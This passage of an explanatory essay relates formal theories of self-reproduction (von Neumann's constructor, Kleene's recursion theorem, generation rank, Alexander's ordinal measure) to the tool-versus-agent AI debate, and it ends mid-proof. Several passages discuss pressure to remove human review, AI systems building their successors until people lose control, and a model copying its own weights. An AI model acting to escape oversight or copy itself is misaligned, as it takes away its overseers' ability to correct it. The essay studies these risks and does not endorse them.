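# What formal theories of self-reproduction say about the line between tool AI and agent AI

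## What separates a tool AI from an agent AI, and why ask about reproduction?

A tool AI produces outputs for people to use and does not pursue outcomes in the world. An agent AI chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The distinction matters for safety because people can read a tool's output and discard it, while an agent may act before anyone checks. In self-reproduction, a machine or organism builds another system that can do the same. Mathematicians and biologists have developed formal theories of this process since the 1940s, when John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to build a copy of itself.

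Reproduction matters to the distinction between tool and agent because AI companies now use AI systems to help build their successors. If a system could produce its own successor with little human help, we could reasonably ask whether it was still a tool. Theories of self-reproduction may help answer this question because they give exact conditions under which a machine can build another like itself, or a better one.

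### Karnofsky's distinction

The usual form of the distinction comes from Holden Karnofsky (2012). *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why his charity evaluator, GiveWell, did not recommend the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the risks of machines far more intelligent than people. The institute's staff assumed that such a machine would maximise a utility function, a numerical score of how good each outcome is. Karnofsky objected that ordinary software, such as Google Maps, does not work this way. Google Maps scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting and look at another. The scores do not depend on whether the driver accepts the suggestion, so they give the program no incentive to trick anyone.

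Karnofsky described the difference with two short sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed data set D. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including the likely effects of A and the other options that scored well. An agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the next step, they can choose which kind of system to release. Karnofsky thought nearly all modern software allowed this separation, and he expected the same of very intelligent machines.

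He also responded to the view that an AI able to rewrite its own code must end up as an agent. He said a tool could go through a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds, or at a set level of intelligence, and produces a new tool. The stopping rule matters a lot here, because someone outside the process sets the number of rounds and someone decides whether to start it again.

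Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the institute, replied the same year in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He pointed out that most software acts without human approval, as when a computer reallocates memory or a trading program executes orders within microseconds. He also thought that the harmless-looking display step involved a hard problem, because a program that explains a complicated plan has to select one explanation among many, and its designers have to specify what makes an explanation good. He borrowed an example from a reader in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The program reports that death is certain because it predicts that the patient will then commit suicide, which removes the disease at no cost. Human approval is also a safeguard only to the extent that people can judge the plan, and they can't judge every plan. If the program proposes a DNA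 sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to confirm that the protein folds as predicted.

### The pressure on tools to become agents

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, accepted that people can build tool AIs but doubted that competition would let them keep using them. The economic half of his argument, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that as engineers speed up some steps of a process, the remaining steps take up a growing share of the total time. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the system's speed. Branwen also cited "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders, but by about 2007 teams were increasingly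 losing because of the human partner's mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Users also mostly want results rather than advice, just as a traveller wants to be at the destination and uses directions only as a substitute.

The other half of the argument is that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and what experiment to run next will often need less data and computation than one that takes whatever its operators supply. Branwen included the design of neural networks among these choices, such as their architecture and training settings. A developer who lets a system make these design choices is handing over part of the job of building the next system.

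Branwen added a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always limit itself to giving answers. He noted that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting does not help. The proof also allows an exact tie, so only evidence can show how large any advantage is and whether it is worth the risk.

Events since then have mostly supported Branwen's view. *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how work at the company changed. Until 2025, staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their own files. By 2026, agents ran code themselves and delegated hours of work to other agents. Human review of the code had become a bottleneck, which Anthropic described as a case of Amdahl's law.

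By 2016, Karnofsky saw a greater risk that tool AI would prove infeasible, though he had not given up on it entirely. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, might make effective agents easier to build than effective tools. He had also come to think that deep learning makes it very hard to see how a system reaches its answers. That weakens the original proposal, because tool mode requires programmers to find the calculating step and separate it from the acting step, and a trained network may not have two separate steps.

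### A causal definition of agency

Karnofsky's test requires looking inside the program for an instruction to execute. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a test that an experimenter can apply from outside. The paper defines an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects.

The paper's simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. Stepping right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 for stepping left, so the mouse goes right. If the experimenter swaps the probabilities of the cheese's location and lets the mouse learn this over repeated trials, stepping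 left finds the cheese with probability 0.70, and the mouse starts to go left. The mouse is an agent because it changes its behaviour when the effects of its actions change. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may block the water perfectly, but it is not an agent, because it would not change shape for a wider pipe.

As a further check, the experimenter cuts the link between choice and result, for instance by making the mouse land on a random square whatever it does, and then moves the cheese again. An agent now has no reason to respond. If the behaviour still changes, something other than its consequences is causing the change, so the method does not count it as a decision.

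The harder cases depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose that someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat on the wall keeps working as before, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues treated most reinforcement-learning systems the same way. The finished policy, the rule that links what the system observes to what it does, is frozen, but training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. They concluded that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. This account of frozen policies fits today's language-model agents less well. If a coding agent is told in its instructions that a command now deletes files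 instead of listing them, it will normally choose another command without retraining.

The two tests can classify the same system differently. An article recommender only displays suggestions, which makes it a tool by Karnofsky's standard. But developers commonly base such a system on a model of the user, fitted to past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to what they read, the model, and therefore the recommendations, would have been different. Kenton and colleagues regarded this as goal-directed influence on the reader. A route planner with a fixed scoring rule shows the same route however drivers react to it, and is a tool on both tests.

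The causal test's answer also depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves out the quantity an agent is pursuing, the test labels the causes of that quantity as the goal. Biologists, who tie agency to self-maintenance, would draw the boundary differently.

### From better machines to successors

The idea that machines might take over the design of machines is much older than the tool/agent debate. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, the statistician I. J. Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine "can be put to work designing an even better machine". He expected an "explosion" to follow, in which people hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. His better-known version, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person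 at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can, including machines better than itself. Good predicted that ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones.

The first step of this argument is fairly secure. If people can design an ultraintelligent machine, a better designer should be able to design a better one. It is less certain how much each later machine would improve on the last, because the design problem may get harder as fast as the designers get better.

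Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for the process in which AI improves AI, and the improved AI is better at making the next improvement. Writers do not always use the term this way. Anthropic reserved it for an AI system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied it to AI that merely speeds up AI research, while reporting that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a better than 60% chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028. Neither usage requires improvements to compound. An autonomous system might build a successor no better than itself, and AI might triple the speed of research once without increasing it further.

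Copying, reproduction and improvement are different processes. An engineer who duplicates the file holding a model's learned parameters has copied the model, but the model has not built anything. Reproduction requires a system to construct another system that can also construct. A car factory does not reproduce, because cars do not build factories. Improvement does not require reproduction. For example, a program can improve an image classifier by tuning it, even though the classifier cannot tune anything. Self-improvement is recursive only if the successor can still build and is better at building than its predecessor.

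### The compiler and Claude

A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into instructions a machine can run. Programmers usually write the first compiler for a new language in an older one. Once the new language is mature enough, they rewrite the compiler in it, and from then on each version compiles the next. Programmers have done this for decades with languages including C and Lisp.

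Such a compiler can even build its own next version and benefit from the improvements for one round, yet nobody calls it an agent. Suppose engineers add a better optimisation method to the source code of version 2. Version 1 compiles that source into a compiler that produces faster programs but still runs at the old speed. When this compiler compiles its own source, the resulting copy also runs faster. Another round changes nothing, because the source is the same and both copies translate it equivalently. Any further gain requires a person to write new source code.

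Anthropic's prospect for Claude sounds similar. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* quoted the company as writing that if AI systems could design, build and train more capable successors on their own, each new Claude "could be built by the version before it". In Anthropic's timeline, future versions are "continuously improved by Claude itself". Building a successor is reproduction, which a compiler can already do, but a compiler cannot continuously improve the versions it builds.

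The causal definition separates tools from agents without mentioning reproduction. A compiler translates the same source in the same way whatever its output does, whereas a coding agent changes its approach when its changes break something. Reproduction is still relevant because Kenton and colleagues' definition often counts the creation process as part of the agent, and AI systems are taking over parts of that process at AI companies. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, although people still chose most of the goals. If earlier AI systems took over those choices as well, the goal-directedness that now comes from engineers would come from the lineage of AI systems. Karnofsky's loop, which a person restarts, could similarly come to restart itself. A test that examines one model at a time could miss both changes.

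A useful criterion must therefore classify the compiler and the route planner as tools and the mouse as an agent, which rules out counting a system as an agent simply because it builds its own next version. A useful criterion must also give a different answer when the danger changes. Kenton and colleagues were concerned about systems that pursue goals competently in conditions their designers did not foresee. Anthropic raised the possibility that rare faults in today's models could compound as models build their successors, until people lose control of them. A laboratory that removes the last human check between training runs changes that risk, even if the model itself stays the same, whereas a team that rewrites its compiler in the compiler's own language closes a reproductive loop without changing the risk.

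## How can a machine build a copy of itself?

A machine that builds things needs instructions. A machine tool that cuts gears follows a drawing or a program for gears, and it can't cut axles until someone supplies one for axles. To build a copy of itself, a machine needs instructions that describe the machine. The copy needs instructions too, or it couldn't build anything. So it seems that the blueprint must contain a blueprint of itself, which must contain another, without end.

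John von Neumann (1966), in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, found that even one blueprint of a machine is too big to fit inside it. The book consists of lectures from 1949 and an unfinished manuscript, which the philosopher Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death. In the manuscript, a machine is a pattern on an endless grid of square cells, and each cell can be in any of 29 states. The description of a machine that fills a rectangle α cells wide and β cells high lists the state of every cell, which takes αβ numbers, and then six more numbers for the rectangle's size and position. Commas separate the numbers and a full stop ends the list. Even if every number fits into one cell, the list takes up 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine of 100 by 100 cells would need a description of at least 20,012 cells, about twice its own size.

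### Following and copying the same description

Von Neumann first solved the problem for a machine surrounded by spare parts. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, compared the setting to a lake with an unlimited supply of simple parts floating on its surface. The parts are switches and delays for handling signals, girders, mechanical hands, and elements that weld, cut or recognise other parts. The machine picks up the parts it needs as they float past. It stores information on a tape made from a zigzag chain of girders, where an extra girder at a joint stands for 1 and its absence stands for 0.

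The machine has three modules. Module A is a constructor. Given a tape that describes any machine X, it collects the parts and assembles X. Module B is a copier, which duplicates any tape without interpreting it. Module C is a controller that switches A and B on and off. None of the modules can reproduce by itself, but together they can if their tape describes all three. The process starts with A + B + C and an attached tape φ(A + B + C), where φ(X) is the tape that describes X.

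1. C switches on B, which turns the tape into three identical tapes.
2. C switches on A, which follows one tape and assembles a new A + B + C from loose parts, using up the tape as it goes.
3. C attaches another tape to the new machine and cuts the machine loose. The last tape stays with the parent.

In von Neumann's lecture, B made only two tapes, so the parent ended up with none. His editor noted that a third tape would leave two complete machines, each able to reproduce.

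The regress stops because the tape describes A, B and C but not itself. The machine follows the tape to build the offspring's body and copies the tape to give the offspring its own. The copier works through the tape piece by piece, so a small machine can handle a description bigger than itself. Von Neumann answered the charge of circularity by pointing out that he had specified A and B to work for any machine X before he chose A + B + C as the machine to describe. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, compares the result to a Lego kit that can read, follow and copy its own instruction manual, which is also made of Lego.

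Von Neumann had B copy a tape rather than the machine itself because a copier has to probe each part to identify it. Probing a working machine may trigger it, so that it changes during the copying, while a tape stays still. He also thought that a machine able to copy any other machine without a description would probably run into logical contradictions, though he did not prove this.

Living cells use DNA in both ways. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* (Rocha, 2025) explains that ribosomes translate genetic instructions into proteins, while polymerases copy the DNA without decoding it. Von Neumann likened his tape to a gene in a 1948 lecture (History of Information, *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*), five years before Watson and Crick described the double helix.

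### How offspring gain abilities

Suppose the tape also describes a fourth module, D, that has nothing to do with reproduction, such as an adder. A parent that consists only of A + B + C, but carries the tape φ(A + B + C + D), will build A + B + C + D and give it a copy of the same tape. The offspring and all its descendants can add, although the parent could not.

Whether offspring inherit a change depends on where it happens. Suppose D is an adder. If an accident alters the adder in a parent's body so that it multiplies, the offspring will still add, because A builds from the tape and ignores the parent's body. If the accident instead alters the part of the tape that describes D, the offspring will multiply and pass on the altered tape. Von Neumann held that a change in the tape's description of A, B or C would make the offspring sterile, since their reproductive machinery would be faulty.

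In *Who Needs Genomes?*, McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp agreed that changes to a machine's building machinery would typically cause sterility, but thought that some might not. They tested the idea in Tierra, a virtual world in which small programs reproduce and compete for computer memory. Their ancestor program carried a coded description of itself, including the lookup table used to decode it. Mutations changed the table in some descendants, which still reproduced true to type. When the researchers put a distant descendant's description into the ancestor's body, the ancestor could not rebuild the descendant, which confirmed that the code had changed. The result shows that a lineage can alter its own building machinery and survive, though it was preliminary, and they did not expect these particular changes to make much difference to evolution.

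Von Neumann's construction allows machines to have improved offspring, but it doesn't make such offspring likely. In *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, McMullin treats the real problem as how machines can keep producing more complex machines without limit. A solution would be a large family of machines, from simple to very complex, in which mutations lead from any member to any other. Each machine should also be able to reproduce itself, so that natural selection can act. McMullin and colleagues pointed out that even then, a lineage gets stuck if simple machines keep outcompeting their slightly more complex neighbours.

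### The critical size

Experience with machines suggests that they make things simpler than themselves. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and it must contain a full description of each part as well as rules for making it. Organisms, however, produce others as complicated as themselves and, over the course of evolution, have produced much more complicated ones. Von Neumann concluded that each pattern holds for machines of a certain size. He wrote that "there exists a critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Above this size, called the complexity threshold, construction "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each machine producing others that are more complex and more capable than itself.

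Von Neumann did not know where the threshold lay. He guessed that a machine built from a dozen or two kinds of simple part would need at least millions of parts. He expected a better estimate before long, but later work did not settle on one number. *From Idea to Reality* gives about 200,000 cells for one machine and its tape in the grid version. Nobody ran that version on a computer until 1995, and then only with simplifications. Chou (1996), in *Self-Replicating Structures in a Cellular Automata Space*, reported that research since the 1950s had produced progressively smaller and simpler self-replicating systems. But Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd (1996), in *Toward a viable, self-reproducing universal computer*, found that existing designs were either capable but too complex to simulate, or simple enough to run but able only to reproduce.

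The threshold also depends on the parts. Rocha noted that parts with rich behaviour allow shorter descriptions, because the description can leave that behaviour out. For example, a gene specifies the amino acids in a protein but doesn't need to include instructions for folding the chain. A critical size measured in girders and switches is therefore a poor guide to the critical size for machines built from more capable parts.

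A deeper problem is that the word "complication" is vague, as von Neumann admitted. He described it as "the potentiality to do things", meaning how involved a machine's purposeful operations are rather than how involved the machine itself is. He hoped that studying examples would lead to a proper definition, as studying simple physical systems had eventually led to the concepts of energy and entropy.

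Whether complexity grows in von Neumann's own example depends on how we define complexity. In that example, the parent A + B + C has a tape that also describes D. The offspring is more complex than its parent if we count working modules, but not if we count the information in the machine and its tape, because the parent already carried the plan for D. Von Neumann said that a description of X is as complex as X on any reasonable view. If we count information, complexity increases only when something changes the tape, such as an accident or an engineer. Later theorists replaced complexity with quantities they could define, and this gave them firm results on when successors must degenerate. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), no single measure of complexity exists for language models, so nobody can locate a model above or below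 von Neumann's threshold.

### Programs that contain their own description

The same apparent regress arises in software. The program `print('hello')` has 14 characters but prints only 5 of them. A program that printed its own text by quoting it in full would have to quote the quotation too, and so on without end. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that programs can avoid this regress, a result now called his second recursion theorem.

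To state it, give every possible program a number, and write P(e) for what program number e computes. Let f be any rule that turns one program number into another and always gives an answer in a finite time. Then there is some number e for which

P(e) = P(f(e)),

meaning that program e and program f(e) give the same output for every input. The rule f may completely change what most programs do, but there is always at least one program whose behaviour it leaves alone.

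The proof uses one number as both a program and that program's input. For any x, let s(x) be the number of a program that runs program x on the input x, treats the result as the number of another program, and runs that program on the user's input. Computing s(x) only requires writing this program down, so it is possible even if program x never finishes. Some program m computes f(s(x)) for every x. Let e = s(m). By the definition of s, program e starts by running m on the input m. The result is f(s(m)), which equals f(e). Program e then runs program f(e) on the user's input, so programs e and f(e) behave identically.

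If f(x) is the number of a program that prints x, the recursion theorem gives a program e that behaves like program f(e), so it prints its own number, e. Zhang and colleagues derived von Neumann's machine similarly, by letting f(x) stand for the construction of the machine that x describes. The theorem covers only the logic, so a physical machine would still need a supply of parts and a place to assemble them.

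They also gave a short program that prints itself. In the programming language Python, a slightly simpler version is:

```
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The first half stores a piece of text under the name `c`. The text is nearly the whole program, with a gap, `%r`, where the text itself belongs. The second half, `print(c % c)`, fills the gap with the text itself and prints the result. Python uses the `c` to the left of the percent sign as a template, so it turns `%%` into a single percent sign. It copies the `c` on the right into the gap, in quotation marks, without acting on anything in it. The output is exactly the original line.

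The stored text corresponds to von Neumann's tape, and the gap in the text corresponds to the tape's missing description of itself. Zhang and colleagues also matched separate pieces of the line to A, B and C. That match is loose because Python's percent sign constructs and copies in a single operation.

The whole program is 41 characters long, so a machine evidently doesn't need great intelligence to refer to itself. It doesn't need goals either. The program would print the same line no matter what effect the printing had, which makes it a tool by the causal test of Kenton and colleagues. Kleene's theorem also doesn't guarantee improvement, since it holds just as well for a rule f that makes programs worse.

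### When the surroundings do the work

The self-printing program relies on Python to interpret it and on a computer to run Python. If the surroundings do still more, anything can reproduce. A computer file multiplies whenever someone copies it, but as Zhang and colleagues observed, the operating system does the copying. Burks gave the extreme case of a grid in which every cell is either 0 or 1, and a cell becomes 1 whenever one of its neighbours is 1. If we call a single 1 a machine, it reproduces in all the neighbouring cells at every step, although the grid's rule does all the copying.

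Burks wanted to exclude such cases by requiring some minimum complexity. He suggested that a self-reproducing machine should also be a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Von Neumann's design can meet this condition. Michael Arbib also worked on self-reproducing universal computers, and *Self-Replication* (Sipper, 1998) dates his models to 1966–69. Arbib made the machines much simpler by giving each cell of the grid more built-in abilities, which moved some of the complexity from the machine into its surroundings.

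In 1973 Gabor Herman showed that Burks's condition was too weak. As McMullin recounts, Herman designed a grid whose cells spread as trivially as a growing crystal, and gave them the working head of a universal computer. The design met Burks's condition even though the computer played no part in the reproduction.

Christopher Langton thought in 1984 that the condition was too strong. We accept that bacteria reproduce without requiring that they can run arbitrary programs. Langton instead required that the machine direct its own reproduction, and that it both decode and copy a stored description. He built a small loop of cells that does this, with the description circulating inside it. McMullin objected, with some hesitation, that the loop meets Langton's condition but still seems trivial. The loop shows that a small machine can both decode and copy a description, but it can only make more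 loops because it has no spare module D in which new abilities could appear.

Growing crystals reproduce on any naive definition, so von Neumann proposed that real self-reproduction must include the ability to undergo inheritable mutations. Researchers have returned to this idea after some years of concentrating on Langton's, according to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024). But inheritance alone does not exclude a copied file. If someone changes a word in a document, all later copies will contain the change. McMullin and colleagues listed photocopying, computer disk copying and DNA replication as processes that can pass on an unlimited variety of changes. The document still fails von Neumann's condition, which also requires it to make the next copy itself.

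Requiring a self-reproducing machine to do all the work would rule out living things, because every organism relies on surroundings it does not make. Plants need sunlight, and a virus uses the protein-making machinery of the cell it infects. Von Neumann remarked that a gene may need to hold only a few cues, because it takes effect inside another organism. His own machine gets its parts ready-made and, in the first version, needs no fuel. He granted that by assuming the parts, he had left out half of the problem, possibly the more important half.

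So requiring strict independence would exclude all known life, while ignoring the surroundings would count every file on a disk as self-reproducing. It is more useful to state which tasks the machine does and which its host does. *Dalek* (Xie, 2026) makes this a formal requirement for software agents. Every mechanism that affects a claim about the machine must belong either to the machine or to a declared list of things the host provides. Any construction the host does is attributed to the host.

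Separating the jobs of constructor, copier and controller helps with borderline cases. A document does none of them. A computer worm does the controller's job when it finds its own file and calls the operating system's copy command, but the host does the copying. A compiler that translates its own source code does the constructor's job, while programmers copy the source code and decide when to run the compiler. Von Neumann's machine does all three jobs, though it still needs the lake to supply its parts.

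### What this means for a language model

A language model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Developers produce the weights by running training code on a large body of data. These pieces fit von Neumann's scheme in two ways, depending on what we treat as the tape.

If the weights are the tape, copying the model means copying a file. McMullin and colleagues called this template reproduction because the parent serves directly as the pattern for the offspring. The weights normally stay fixed while a model runs, so von Neumann's worry about copying a machine that is changing does not apply. The same was true of the original programs in Tierra, which copied themselves in memory without a separate description. If a developer adjusts a model's weights to make it better at chemistry, every later copy inherits the improvement. But the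 weights do nothing without software to run them and chips to run the software, and the file contains neither.

Alternatively, we can treat the training code and data as the tape, and the weights as the body that training builds. This is closer to how a successor is built, because a change to the code or data affects the next model. Adding medical textbooks to the data is like changing module D. If the model helps to build its successors, a change that damages its ability to program is more like a fault in module A.

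A model and its training code differ from von Neumann's machine and its tape in several ways. Training code doesn't list the model's weights the way the tape lists the state of every cell. Training has to find the weights, and two runs of the same code can produce different ones. Genes resemble training code in this respect, since they leave protein folding to physics. Data centres, training software and engineers also do most of the construction, rather than the model itself, and Xie counts them as part of the host. Finally, von Neumann's machine only follows and copies its tape, so the tape changes only by accident or from outside. A model that edits training code is deliberately rewriting the tape, which none of von Neumann's modules A, B and C can do.

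Xie's own system, Dalek, shows how much of the scheme one can build today. Its description is a set of text files, and small programs act as constructor, copier and controller. A language model and a compiler take the place of module D. The model writes code for a new ability, the compiler checks it, and code that passes goes into the description, so descendants inherit it. The host provides only storage, networking and the means to run programs. However, Dalek calls its language model remotely, so its offspring inherit the instructions for reaching the model but not its weights.

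A more basic difference is that a language model does not normally read its own weights. Zhang and colleagues found no established evidence that deployed models can access and control their weights, which are far too large for a model to take in at once. They compared such a model to one of von Neumann's machines without its blueprint. An agent built around a model may be able to rewrite the surrounding code, to which Kleene's theorem applies directly, but it usually does not change the model itself. Zhang and colleagues conjectured that a system can't keep improving itself without a usable description of what it is improving.

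A computer stores a model's weights as a finite string of bits, which it can copy exactly, and Kleene's theorem applies to any finite string. This makes one part of their argument weak, the claim that a model could only ever represent itself approximately, with errors that build up over time, because weights are numbers and not symbols. The real obstacle is that nobody, human or machine, can tell from billions of weights what changing some of them would do.

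This obstacle matters less for copying than for design. Von Neumann's copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it, and a model with access to the right computer could copy its weights file the same way. Building a better successor requires identifying which changes would help. That is hard to do by inspecting the weights, but a model can edit the training code, which is ordinary text, and test the resulting model.

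## Can a machine build a successor more capable than itself?

Von Neumann showed that a machine can build offspring with an ability it lacks, as long as its tape describes that ability. *Theoretical Background*, a section of NASA's study *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, notes that he left largely untouched the question of whether a line of machines could go on improving. Some later theorists proved that descendants can improve forever, and others proved that they must get worse. These results are compatible because the theorists measured different things and made different assumptions about what the parent knows.

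### Descendants that prove more and more theorems

In *The Abstract Theory of Self-Reproduction* (1964), the logician John Myhill showed that a machine can have an endless line of descendants, each better than its parent in the narrow sense that it can prove every theorem its parent can and at least one more. He set aside physical parts and cellular grids. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes his approach as a rigorous framework in which systems use symbolic descriptions to produce copies or variants of themselves.

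A simple construction shows how this can go on forever. Let machine M₀ print everything that follows from a list of axioms T₀, all of them true and together strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind cannot prove their own consistency, meaning that no contradiction follows from them. So let M₀ build a machine M₁ with the axioms

T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent".

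M₁ can prove everything M₀ can, plus one truth that M₀ can't. M₁ then builds M₂ by the same rule, with the axioms T₁ + "T₁ is consistent", and so on. Each added statement is true, because true axioms never lead to a contradiction. The instructions for the whole line are finite, since every machine carries the same short rule for building the next.

This is a weak kind of improvement. M₁ need not be better than M₀ at chemistry or programming. It is also no better at improving its offspring, because the thousandth machine adds one axiom by the same rule as the first. The line of machines therefore improves without end, but this is not recursive self-improvement. None of the machines is an agent by the causal test of Kenton and colleagues, since each one follows the rule whatever the result.

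A line of successors can also continue forever without improving. *The Recursion Theorem and Infinite Sequences* (2008) uses Kleene's theorem to construct an endless sequence of programs, each of which outputs only the number of the next. The numbers grow, but every program does the same trivial job.

### How far a line of machines can run

Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, asked whether offspring keep their parent's ability to reproduce. They worked with what they called generation systems. Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, cites a definition by Menezes and Kabamba in which a generation system has four parts:

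- U, a set that contains everything in the system, including failed products
- M, the members of U that are machines, such as robots, microbes or lines of code
- R, the resources that machines can use
- G, a rule that gives the product G(m, r) when machine m works on resource r

A machine's generation rank is the length of the longest line of machines that can descend from it. Suppose A can build B, B can build C, and C can build only parts such as bolts. C has rank 0 because it can't build a machine. B has rank 1 because C can follow it, and A has rank 2 because B and then C can follow it.

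Rank falls from parent to offspring for a simple reason. If m builds m′, and m′ can start a line of k further machines, then m can start a line of k + 1, namely m′ and the machines that follow it. So

rank(m) ≥ rank(m′) + 1.

A machine of finite rank must therefore outrank everything it builds. The loss is permanent, because the same inequality applies to all its descendants.

If C gets a drawing that lets it build A, the line repeats A, B, C without end. All three machines then have infinite rank, and the inequality no longer forces rank to fall, because infinity plus one is still infinity. They reproduce together, although none directly builds a copy of itself.

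Kabamba and colleagues proved that building lowers rank strictly and irreversibly "in most cases". They also proved that a machine can avoid this if and only if its rank reaches a threshold, which they named after von Neumann. From it they derived two other thresholds: the least information needed to specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate, and the shortest length of that machine's description in a given language. These thresholds are more exact than von Neumann's guess of millions of parts, but the length still depends on the language.

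Rank depends on the surroundings too. In the example, C's rank went from 0 to infinity when it received a drawing, although its body did not change. Rank also does not measure how well a machine does anything other than continue the line, so the machines in a line of infinite rank may get better at welding, get worse at it or stay the same.

Considering one parent at a time can miss reproduction that requires several machines to work together. Suppose that robots D and E can each hold only one end of a frame. Neither can build a machine alone, but together they can build another D and another E. Gitik covered such cases with an alternative definition that leaves out U. In this definition, G takes a set of machines and a set of resources and returns a set of machines, so the pair counts as self-replicating although neither robot does. Gitik also let machines serve as raw material once they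 have done their work, but excluded the trivial case in which a resource is already the finished machine.

With a single resource, a machine m reproduces itself if and only if G(m) = m, which makes m a fixed point of G. In two of Gitik's examples, the machines are functions and building means taking the derivative. The function t³ produces 3t², then 6t, then 6, then 0. Each offspring is simpler than its parent until the sequence reaches zero, which reproduces itself perfectly. The exponential function eᵗ also reproduces itself perfectly, because it is its own derivative. Perfect reproduction is therefore possible both for a rich machine and for one that does nothing.

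### The robot arm

Kabamba and colleagues applied their theory to a simulated two-jointed robot arm that moves in a plane. The arm assembles another arm from components, placing them with some error. Reproduction succeeds if every component lands within a set tolerance. Because of the arm's geometry, a badly assembled arm places components less accurately, so errors can grow from one generation to the next until reproduction fails. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the tolerance is 1 millimetre and the first arm's error of 0.1 millimetres doubles with each generation. The next four errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.6 millimetres, so the fifth arm is out of tolerance.

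When the researchers added sensors and feedback control, the arm corrected its errors and the line continued. The rank and information thresholds they calculated correctly predicted the outcome in both cases. This tests the theory's consistency more than its accuracy for real robots, because the predictions and the simulation used the same description of the arm.

Error correction keeps a line of arms from getting worse, but it doesn't improve them, because the feedback pulls each new arm back towards the original design. It would remove an accidental improvement along with the faults, so an improvement lasts only if something changes the design itself.

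Language models can degenerate in a similar way. In model collapse, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, successive models train on text that earlier models wrote, and their output becomes less varied. Developers can correct this by adding fresh data from other sources or by filtering out bad text.

### Alexander's measure of mathematical knowledge

Alexander (2020), in *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law*, concluded that under certain conditions an idealised artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can attempt any reasonable, well-defined task, can't build a successor that matches its own mathematical knowledge unless it has help.

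His measure starts with programs that print other programs. The program `End` stops without printing anything and has size 0. `Print('End')` prints a program of size 0, so its size is 1. A program that prints `Print('End')` has size 2. Another program prints `End`, then keeps wrapping the last text it printed in `Print('...')` and printing the result, forever. It prints programs of sizes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so its size must be greater than every whole number.

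Mathematicians measure such sizes with ordinals, which extend the whole numbers to infinite values. The first infinite ordinal is ω, and the next is ω + 1. A program's size is the smallest ordinal greater than the size of every program it prints. The looping program therefore has size ω, and a program that prints the looping program has size ω + 1.

A program has a size only if everything it prints is also a program with a size, and every chain of printing must end at a program that prints nothing. Alexander called such programs Intuitive Ordinal Notations. A program that prints itself is not one, because its chain never ends.

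The measure works much like generation rank, with printing in place of building. But the looping program has no counterpart among A, B and C. It can start chains of any finite length, but none that go on forever. Its outputs are therefore all smaller than it is, even though its size is infinite.

An AGI's score is the smallest ordinal greater than the sizes of all the programs it knows to be notations. In the technical sense used here, the AGI knows a fact if it would list that fact when told to spend eternity listing everything it knows, and it also knows everything that follows logically from what it knows. It is truthful if everything it knows is true.

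Alexander argued that a high score takes creativity. An AGI with a technique for naming large ordinals can repeat it, but it needs a new idea to go beyond what repetition can reach. No AGI can reach the top of the scale, because no program can list all the notations. Such a program would itself be a notation for an ordinal larger than every ordinal on its list, including its own, which is impossible. He accepted that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for the measure than "intelligence".

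### Why the parent scores higher

Alexander proved that if a truthful AGI, X, builds another truthful AGI, Y, and knows both Y's code and that Y is truthful, then X has a higher score than Y.

1. Imagine telling Y to spend eternity listing programs that it knows to be notations, including the largest it can think of. Call the list L.
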